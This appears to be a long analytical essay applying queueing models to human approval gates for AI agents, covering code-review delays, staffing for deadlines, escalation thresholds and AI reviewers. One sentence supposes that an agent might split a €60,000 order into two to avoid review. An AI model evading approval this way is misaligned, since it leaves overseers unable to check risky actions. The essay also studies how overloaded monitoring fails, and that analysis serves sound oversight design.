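The load per reviewer may also have grown by less than 43%, because the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%, according to Pipeline Mag. If the new reviewers spent as much time reviewing as the old ones and the total workforce didn't change, each reviewer's load grew by about 25%. Matching the 49% rise would then require a starting utilization of about 57%. The table gives approximate results for reviewers with separate lists.

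| Utilization before agents | Rise in time at the gate, load up 43% | Rise in time at the gate, load up 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 180% | 60% |
| 75% | no long-run average | 300% |

An average across firms could also hide large differences. If five firms in six started at 30% utilization and the sixth at 60%, a 43% rise in load would lengthen reviews by just under 50% on average. The delay would be modest at most firms, but reviews at the sixth would take nearly three times as long. Queueing models predict that delays will be concentrated in this way, so comparing firms whose reviewers were already busy with firms whose reviewers had time to spare would be a much better test than the average.

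A more serious problem for the M/M/1 explanation is that completed tasks rose less than pull requests. A gate at 62% utilization delays work a little but still processes everything that reaches it. If queueing were the whole explanation, completed tasks would have risen about as much as pull requests.

If reviewers were already working at full capacity when requests rose, output could stay flat, but the backlog would keep growing. With a 23% rise in requests, the backlog would grow over six months by about 1.4 months' worth of the old volume, and review times would still be rising. Chen and Stratton's averages could hide this trend, but a monthly count of open pull requests would show it.

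At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most of the extra work was merged. Developers each opened about twice as many pull requests, while the share eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%. This was partly because the company let more changes skip careful human review, so the case doesn't show that an unchanged approval gate can absorb the extra load.

Its delays follow the pattern a queue would produce. As the load on reviewers grew, the 90th-percentile time for pull requests with a human comment rose from 63 hours to about 114. It then fell to 73 as more changes skipped careful review. But these times include writing the code, and the changes that still received comments in 2026 may have differed from earlier ones.

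### Poorer drafts

The calculation above uses the rise in returned work as an input, and that rise accounts for much of the delay. With a starting utilization of 44% and no change in the share sent back, 23% more pull requests would have lengthened reviews by only about 22%. A long queue doesn't explain why reviewers send back more work. If anything, the evidence on review depth suggests that busy reviewers comment less.

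Chen and Stratton propose that agents produce drafts of lower quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests for problems from a coding benchmark. They would not have merged many that passed the benchmark's automated tests. Code can therefore pass the tests an agent is able to run and still need work from a reviewer. The pull requests came from AI agents of 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may write code that needs fewer corrections.

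He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then took about 20% longer to be merged. He and colleagues describe this as the expected result of limited review capacity. But the other pull requests mostly faced the same busy reviewers, so congestion should have slowed both kinds. The gap more likely comes from something about the AI-written changes, such as their difficulty, or from reviewers leaving them until later.

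In the same comparison, AI-written drafts received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which gives little support to the idea that they need more repair. Awan also found that developers wrote 76.8% longer pull-request descriptions and tested their code slightly more after their projects began using agents. Longer descriptions may help reviewers, but they also take longer to read.

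If poor drafts are the main cause, adding reviewers would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of corrections.

### Stricter rules and scarce reviewers

Reviewers may also send back more work because their employer has told them to be stricter. According to Pipeline Mag, a junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated code had caused outages at the engineer's company, which then required a senior engineer to approve such code. The junior engineer depended on a single senior colleague, who could review the work about once a week. Such a rule could increase both returns and waiting times, even if the drafts were no worse. Woodruff notes that this is one anecdote from 21 interviews.

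Rules like this can overload one person while the team as a whole has plenty of time. Suppose five reviewers, one of them senior, are each busy 44% of the time. If AI writes half of the requests and only the senior reviewer may approve those, approving them would take 110% of that reviewer's available time. The team's average utilization is still 44%, but the senior reviewer's backlog grows without limit.

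This is a queueing explanation, but it calls for a different remedy from a general shortage of reviewers, because adding a junior reviewer would not shorten the senior reviewer's queue. The problem may be common, since Woodruff reports that in the November data 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. But people may prefer to review code they know, so the figure doesn't show how often nobody else could have done the review.

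A reviewer who is rarely available can also cause long delays without being busy. If the senior engineer reviews the list once a week and clears it every time, a new pull request waits three and a half days on average. Each return adds another week, assuming the author makes the corrections before the next session. When the share of pull requests sent back rises from 13% to 25%, the average time to approval rises by about 28%. This increase doesn't depend on the number of requests, because the reviewer clears them all each session.

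### Time that authors spend on revisions

The recorded review time for a pull request usually includes the time its author spends making corrections. It therefore grows when the reviewer sends the request back more often, even if the reviewer always responds at once.

Returns alone could explain the 49% rise only if each one added about 4.4 times the time a pull request takes when the reviewer approves it without returning it. If approval without a return takes half a day, each return would have to add more than two days. Some authors will take that long to revise, especially if they have started other work, but an agent can often produce a new version within minutes. The wait for another review would then matter more than the time spent on the revision.

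Delays after approval can explain the gap between pull requests and finished work, but not the longer reviews. *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, cites figures from CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code. CircleCI customers' runs on the main version of their code succeeded 70.8% of the time, the lowest rate in more than five years. A failed run can hold up a change that a reviewer has already approved.

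An early version of Chen and Stratton's study found that faster coding had not produced more features. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, lists other possible reasons for this. Teams may have spent the saved time on testing or old technical problems, or used AI mainly for low-risk maintenance. The November figures suggest that each completed task took about 19% more pull requests than before. Some of the extra pull requests may have fixed problems that nobody had recorded as tasks.

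### Records that would separate the explanations

Separating these explanations requires knowing how long each review waited to start and how long the reviewer spent reading. Code platforms rarely record both, because their ordinary logs show when a reviewer submits a comment or an approval, but not when the reviewer starts to read.

He and colleagues split the time after a pull request opens into two periods, before and after the first comment or review by a human other than the author. The first period includes the wait and the reviewer's first reading. The second includes the author's revisions and any waits for later reviews. Neither period corresponds to waiting time or service time in a queueing model.

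In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, the wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9% and "active review" by 58.5%, according to Woodruff. Total time rose by 56.1%, less than either part, so the two parts either don't cover the whole period or come from different samples or separate estimates.

If active review meant the reviewer's own time, these figures would be evidence against rising congestion. In the M/M/1 model, the wait divided by the review time is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilization. The wait and the review time rose by nearly the same percentage, so utilization would hardly have changed, and the slowdown would have come from each review taking more of the reviewer's time.

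But active review probably includes time when nobody was reading. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more time on each pull request, with 35.7% more pull requests to review, total review work would have more than doubled. Woodruff reports that review labour rose by only 43.4%. If that figure measures the time people spent reviewing, they spent only about 6% more time on each pull request. Most of the extra delay would then be waiting or revision, which fits queueing, scarce reviewers and slow corrections better than longer reading. This conclusion depends on how Chen and Stratton estimated review labour, which Woodruff doesn't explain.

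A company could find out which explanation is right by keeping a more detailed log, because each explanation predicts different changes in the records. For each review, the log would record when the request arrived, when the reviewer opened it, how long they actively read it and when they answered. For returned work, it would also record when the author submitted the new version.

| Explanation | What the log would show |
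|---|---|
| Too many requests for all reviewers | longer waits when more requests are open, with no change in reading time |
| Poorer drafts | more reading time and more returns for the same reviewer under the same rules |
| Stricter approval rules | a jump in returns or waits on the date of the new rule, only for the code it covers |
| Slow revisions by authors | a longer gap between a return and the new version |
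| Scarce senior reviewers | long waits for their approval while other reviewers are free |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they can compound. For example, poorer drafts create more reviews, which lengthen the queue. The log would therefore need to include the number of open requests when each new one arrives and the hours each reviewer had available. An analyst could then estimate utilization from the log instead of choosing a value that fits the delay.

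The analyst could then test the model on new data. Suppose the log shows that reviewers were at 44% utilization before the agents arrived and that the load on each has since grown by 43%. If the wait before each review has risen much more than the model predicts, something other than the volume of work is delaying the requests. The analyst could also compare ordinary weeks with weeks when a reviewer was on holiday, because a holiday reduces review capacity without changing the quality of the drafts.

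## How can a gate be kept within its reviewers' capacity?

A team could use the same log to work out how often its answers come too late. An answer is useful only if it comes before events make the action obsolete or, if the action has already gone ahead, while somebody can still undo it. A short average wait doesn't guarantee this, because some requests wait much longer than the average.

### Staffing for a deadline

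When reviewers share one line, the M/M/c model gives the share of requests that wait longer than a time t:

P(wait > t) = C · e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

Here C is the Erlang C probability that a request has to wait, and cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity in requests per hour.

With five reviewers and 40 requests an hour, the probability that a request has to wait (C) is 55% and spare capacity is 10 requests an hour, so 4.5% of requests wait more than 15 minutes. At 45 requests an hour, C rises to 76%, spare capacity halves, and 22% of requests wait that long. An increase of one-eighth in requests therefore makes the share waiting more than 15 minutes nearly five times as large.

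Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that agents' output can, without anyone noticing, exceed what people can review. The share of late answers is a better warning sign than the average wait, which in this example rises only from 3.3 to 9.2 minutes.

A manager can also start from the deadline. If no more than a share ε of requests may wait longer than t, the team needs spare capacity of at least

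cμ − λ = ln(C/ε)/t

For 5% and 15 minutes, with C at 55%, that is 9.6 requests an hour. Halving the deadline nearly doubles the spare capacity needed.

Besanson compares the deadline with the average wait, but this test is too lenient. Suppose 45 purchase orders an hour reach the five reviewers and each needs an answer within 10 minutes. The average wait before review is 9.2 minutes, which passes the test, but a third of the orders wait longer than 10 minutes. Once review time is included, 56% of answers are late, assuming late orders stay in line. Adding reviewers can't entirely solve this, because 19% of reviews in the model take more than 10 minutes on their own.

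### What each remedy costs

The table applies several remedies to the gate with five reviewers and 45 requests an hour. The figures for equal review times are approximate.

| Change | Term it affects | Average wait | Wait over 15 minutes | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9.2 minutes | 22% | nothing |
| Escalate 40 requests an hour | λ | 3.3 minutes | 4.5% | review of one request in nine |
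| Cut reviews to 5 minutes 20 seconds | μ | 3.0 minutes | 3.3% | 40 seconds of checking per request |
| Make every review last 6 minutes | cs² | 5 minutes | 6% | extra time for hard requests |
| Add a sixth reviewer | c | 1.7 minutes | 1% | a salary |
| Turn requests away when ten are open | λ, at busy times | 1.9 minutes | under 0.1% | review of 7.6% of requests |
| Put the most urgent fifth first | order of service | 9.2 minutes | 22% | speed for the other requests |

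Adding a reviewer is the only change here that doesn't reduce the time or attention any request gets, as long as the new reviewer knows the work as well as the others do.

A gate can escalate fewer actions with little loss of oversight if the AI system's risk scores are highest for the actions most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. If each system took 115 actions an hour, the first would send about 45 requests an hour and the second about 34. With five reviewers, 22% of the first system's requests would wait more than 15 minutes, but only 0.6% of the second's would.

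Besanson suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. Halving the number of requests lowers utilization as much as doubling the team. But an agent with that summary might split a €60,000 order into two smaller ones, which would avoid the review without removing the risk.

Escalating less could make a gate safer if reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the reviewer saw all 125 actions and 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet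 measured how fast people tire when they review agents' actions.

Teams may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the same actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe.

Cutting the time reviewers spend searching for information can shorten reviews without making them worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change. Including that evidence with each request might make reviews shorter and more accurate.

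A limit on open requests protects those already in line, but the requests it turns away may just wait elsewhere. A blocking gate inherently limits each agent to one open request.

Software projects have begun to set such limits. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026. It describes limits on how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open, and projects that have turned pull requests off entirely. A limit per contributor prevents one busy agent from filling the whole queue.

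### Which requests to review first

Reordering the queue moves delay from some requests to others. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) traces this principle to a conservation law that Leonard Kleinrock published in 1965. If reviews take equally long on average and reviewers never sit idle while requests wait, the average wait over all requests stays the same whatever the priorities.

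Suppose one request in five in the example is urgent, and reviewers always take urgent requests first but don't interrupt a review in progress. Urgent requests then wait 1.1 minutes on average, and almost none wait more than 15 minutes. The others wait 11.2 minutes on average, and 27% of them wait more than 15 minutes.

The benefit of priority shrinks as more requests get it. If agents can label their own requests and mark 90% as urgent, the urgent requests wait 4.8 minutes and the remaining 10% wait 48 minutes.

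Urgency isn't the only consideration when review times differ. Suppose requests A and B are both waiting, their reviews take τ(A) and τ(B), and each hour of delay costs h(A) and h(B). Reviewing A first delays B at a cost of h(B)τ(A), and reviewing B first delays A at a cost of h(A)τ(B). A should therefore go first if

h(A)/τ(A) > h(B)/τ(B)

Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c stands for the cost of delay instead of the number of reviewers. The rule puts a 6-minute review whose delay costs €10 an hour ahead of a one-hour review whose delay costs €60 an hour. It assumes that the cost of delay grows steadily, so it doesn't suit requests that become worthless at a fixed deadline.

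Elmachtoub and colleagues let the manager choose the length of service as well as the order. Longer service is worth more to the customer but delays everyone else. With two types of customer, the best plan can be to serve the more patient type first and give them short service, if there are enough of them. When patience varies continuously, the most impatient customers get the shortest service and the highest priority.

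The model was designed for AI services and assumes that every customer benefits equally from longer service. But at an approval gate, the urgent requests may also be the riskiest, and if so, they shouldn't get the shortest reviews.

In a case study based on trials of a coding agent, at lower loads, choosing only the order of service worked as well as choosing both the order and the length of service. Near full capacity, adjusting the length mattered more, because reordering the queue doesn't reduce the total work.

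### Escalation rules that respond to the backlog

An escalation rule with a constant review cost, such as the one in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, does not depend on the backlog. A rule that does can escalate less when the queue is long.

Suppose the gate that receives 45 requests an hour normally reviews all of them, but lets the least risky fifth through unreviewed whenever ten or more are open. About 4.5% of requests then skip review. The average wait is 3.5 minutes, and 3% of reviewed requests wait more than 15 minutes. If the gate instead always let the least risky 4.5% through, the average wait would be 5.7 minutes, and 12% would wait more than 15 minutes.

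However, the fixed rule skips review only for the safest requests. The responsive rule shortens waits by also skipping review for somewhat riskier requests when reviewers are busy.

Wang and Rachev derive the best threshold for a model in which the AI system decides any case it doesn't escalate. Let A(s) be the expected cost of letting it decide a case with risk score s, F the fixed cost of a review, and q the number of open cases. The system should escalate when

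A(s) ≥ F + [V(q + 1) − V(q)]

V(q) is the expected future cost when q cases are open, so the bracketed term is the cost of adding one more case. That cost grows with the backlog, which raises the threshold.

The rule was tested in a simulation of content moderation, with 10 tasks arriving a minute and five reviewers who could each handle 1.2 a minute. The average cost was 26.05 for a rule that responded to both the backlog and the AI's reliability, 27.00 for one that responded mainly to the backlog, and 58.37 for a fixed threshold.

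The fixed threshold was a poor comparison. It left an average of 0.22 tasks open, so by Little's law it escalated less than 3% of tasks and left the reviewers idle more than 95% of the time. The paper's stated costs imply that a fixed threshold that escalated about half of the tasks would have cost about 22, less than either responsive rule. The best responsive rule should do at least as well as any fixed one, because it could keep its threshold constant, so the figures for the responsive rules are doubtful too. The simulation therefore doesn't show how much such a rule saves.

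Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. For each social media post, the platform estimates the harm the AI's decision would cause over the post's lifetime if nobody reviewed it. It sends the post to reviewers only if that harm, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting.

The paper measures a rule's excess loss against an ideal in which reviewers see, without delay, every post they have capacity for. If the AI decides everything, or people review everything, this loss can grow in proportion to how long posts stay up. Under the paper's rule, it grows no faster than the square root of that time.

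In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, the rule's excess loss stayed close to zero, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of those rules adjusted to the current arrival rate and number of reviewers, so tracking the staffing schedule wasn't enough.

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a service desk where a chatbot can try each request before a person does. Using the chatbot costs money, so their rule switches it on for a type of request only when

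r · p · Q ≥ V

where r is the cost of leaving such a request unfinished, p the chatbot's chance of success, Q the number of such requests waiting and V a constant. The staff work on the type with the largest product of r, Q and the rate at which they finish such requests. The system starts without knowing the chatbot's success rates or the staff's speeds and estimates both as it runs. Montanari and colleagues prove that its average excess cost per request shrinks towards zero as the number of requests grows.

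In simulations, the rule cost less than always or never using the chatbot. But those two alternatives also ignored the backlog when assigning staff, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the chatbot threshold.

The model counts requests left unfinished at the end, but not how long people waited before then. With the value of V used in the proof and 10,000 requests, about 98 requests of one simulated type would have to be waiting before the chatbot switched on. A gate with a 15-minute deadline would need a much lower V.

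### When the AI becomes less reliable

A change in the AI system's surroundings can increase both its errors and its escalations. Escalating even more cases could help reviewers catch the errors, but it would also add to their backlog, which is a reason to escalate less.

Wang and Rachev show that either effect can be larger. When the AI gets worse, the threshold should fall if the added harm from its errors outweighs the added harm from congestion. They assume it does and consider this typical of high-stakes work. If the AI is likely to stay unreliable for long, the team may need to save some capacity for the worst cases.

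They also give a limit beyond which no threshold works. At each level of reliability, people must review some minimum number of cases to keep errors within the organisation's tolerance. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds the reviewers' capacity, either the backlog will keep growing or errors will exceed that tolerance.

Suppose safety requires a team of five reviewers to check 40 requests an hour normally and 60 when the AI is unreliable. Together they can check 50 an hour, so the backlog won't grow indefinitely if the AI is unreliable less than half of the time. Requests can still miss their deadlines, however. If the AI is unreliable for one eight-hour day, the backlog grows by about 80 requests, and a request arriving at the end of that day waits more than an hour and a half.

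The model also assumes that the team always knows how reliable the AI is. In practice, people often learn this by reviewing its work, so a rule that cuts reviews when the queue is long also reduces the evidence of a problem. The risk scores used to decide which requests skip review may also have become less accurate.

In one simulation by Lykouris and Weng, 95% of one type of post was harmful, but a rule that learned only from the posts it chose for review never sent that type to reviewers, because another type had a longer queue and took all the review time. Their solution reserves one place in the queue for a post of a type the system is unsure about, so that it can learn from the review. A team at an approval gate could similarly keep reviewing a random sample of the requests that its rule would let through.

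If the AI is failing and the reviewers are at capacity, the team can also slow or stop the agents. Waymo did this when it suspended its service during the San Francisco power cut.

### What to do with unanswered requests

Some requests will still miss their deadline, and the software then has to deny the action, allow it or keep waiting.

Besanson argues that the software should deny actions that reviewers don't answer. Allowing them would remove human oversight whenever reviewers are too busy, which is the opposite of what the European Union's AI Act requires. Besanson also rejects waiting without a time limit, calling it "deferred autonomy" rather than oversight.

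The table shows how quickly unanswered requests can increase. It assumes that there are five reviewers and that a request leaves the queue if nobody starts reviewing it within 10 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Share that expire | Expired requests per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| 45 | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 60 | 19% | 11 |

If the software allows requests that expire before review, a 50% rise in volume leads to about twelve times as many unreviewed actions. A fault that makes agents send more requests would therefore let more of them through unreviewed. If the software denies expired requests, the same number of actions fail, many of which a reviewer would have approved. If requests never expire, then at 60 requests an hour the backlog grows by 10 an hour.

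In Besanson's design, an agent has to make a new plan when a person refuses its request, but a timeout ends the whole task. Leaving a request unanswered can therefore do more damage than refusing it.

Denial may also be the more dangerous choice in urgent work. If a security agent asks to disconnect a server that an attacker has entered, denying the request leaves the attacker inside. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, K the harm it would then do, and B the loss from blocking a correct action. Denial has the lower expected cost if

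pK > (1 − p)B

Suppose 2% of purchase orders are wrong and each wrong one costs €50,000, so allowing an order without review loses €1,000 on average. If blocking a correct order costs €200, the software should deny orders that no reviewer has answered. If blocking a correct order costs €5,000 because a production line stops, allowing unanswered orders is cheaper on average. A company might still deny them to avoid a rare but very large loss, especially if one fault could make many orders wrong at once.

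In Lykouris and Weng's model, the AI's decision takes effect immediately and stands until a reviewer reverses it. This works for reversible actions, such as hiding a post. The security agent could likewise disconnect the server for an hour while it waits for an answer. For urgent, irreversible actions, neither acting without review nor waiting is safe, so the team needs to keep a reviewer free.

Besanson's framework sets rules separately for each class of action, so a company doesn't have to choose one default for the whole gate.

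### AI reviewers

Many software teams now use AI to review code as well as write it. In principle, this can relieve human reviewers by shortening each review, reducing the work they send back, or handling some requests without them.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey on the subject, found no sign that AI review alone solves the problem. Developers who used AI for review were no less likely than other developers to have difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The paper draws on interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft.

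The tools may still save time. Developers with the most to review may be the most likely to use them, which would hide a benefit. The survey also relied on self-reports, and about 9% of those invited took part.

Developers reported that AI helped with the speed and quality of reviews. In one part of the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said AI tools could clear up minor problems first. But 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, so some of the time saved may have gone into this checking.

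Developers rated organisational support for reviewing among the most useful remedies, along with moving work from reviewers back to authors. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to complete rounds of AI review before submitting a change.

Having AI check work before human review could shorten waits by reducing repeat reviews. Suppose the five reviewers receive 36 new requests an hour and 20% of reviews send work back, for a total of 45 reviews an hour, including repeats. If the AI check halves the share sent back, the total falls to 40, and in the queueing model the share of requests that wait more than 15 minutes falls from 22% to 4.5%.

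Small additions to review time can cancel this gain. If the AI also leaves comments that take the human reviewer 40 seconds to read, each review takes 6 minutes 40 seconds, and the share of reviews that wait more than 15 minutes goes back up to 21%. A team could benefit from AI review in one respect and still find it just as hard to keep up.

An AI reviewer that approves requests by itself reduces human reviewers' work much more, but no human approves those requests. Besanson advises against having a second language model judge whether an action is acceptable, because its answers can be as unpredictable as those of the model it checks. Besanson prefers fixed rules about things like amounts and identities, which software can check in milliseconds. Such rules can't be used to judge whether a design is sound, so they suit payments better than code.

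AI already reviews much of the code that AI writes. Rahman and colleagues summarise research in which automated agents account for a substantial part of the activity on AI-written pull requests that get any review, and the people involved often direct the agent instead of examining the code independently.
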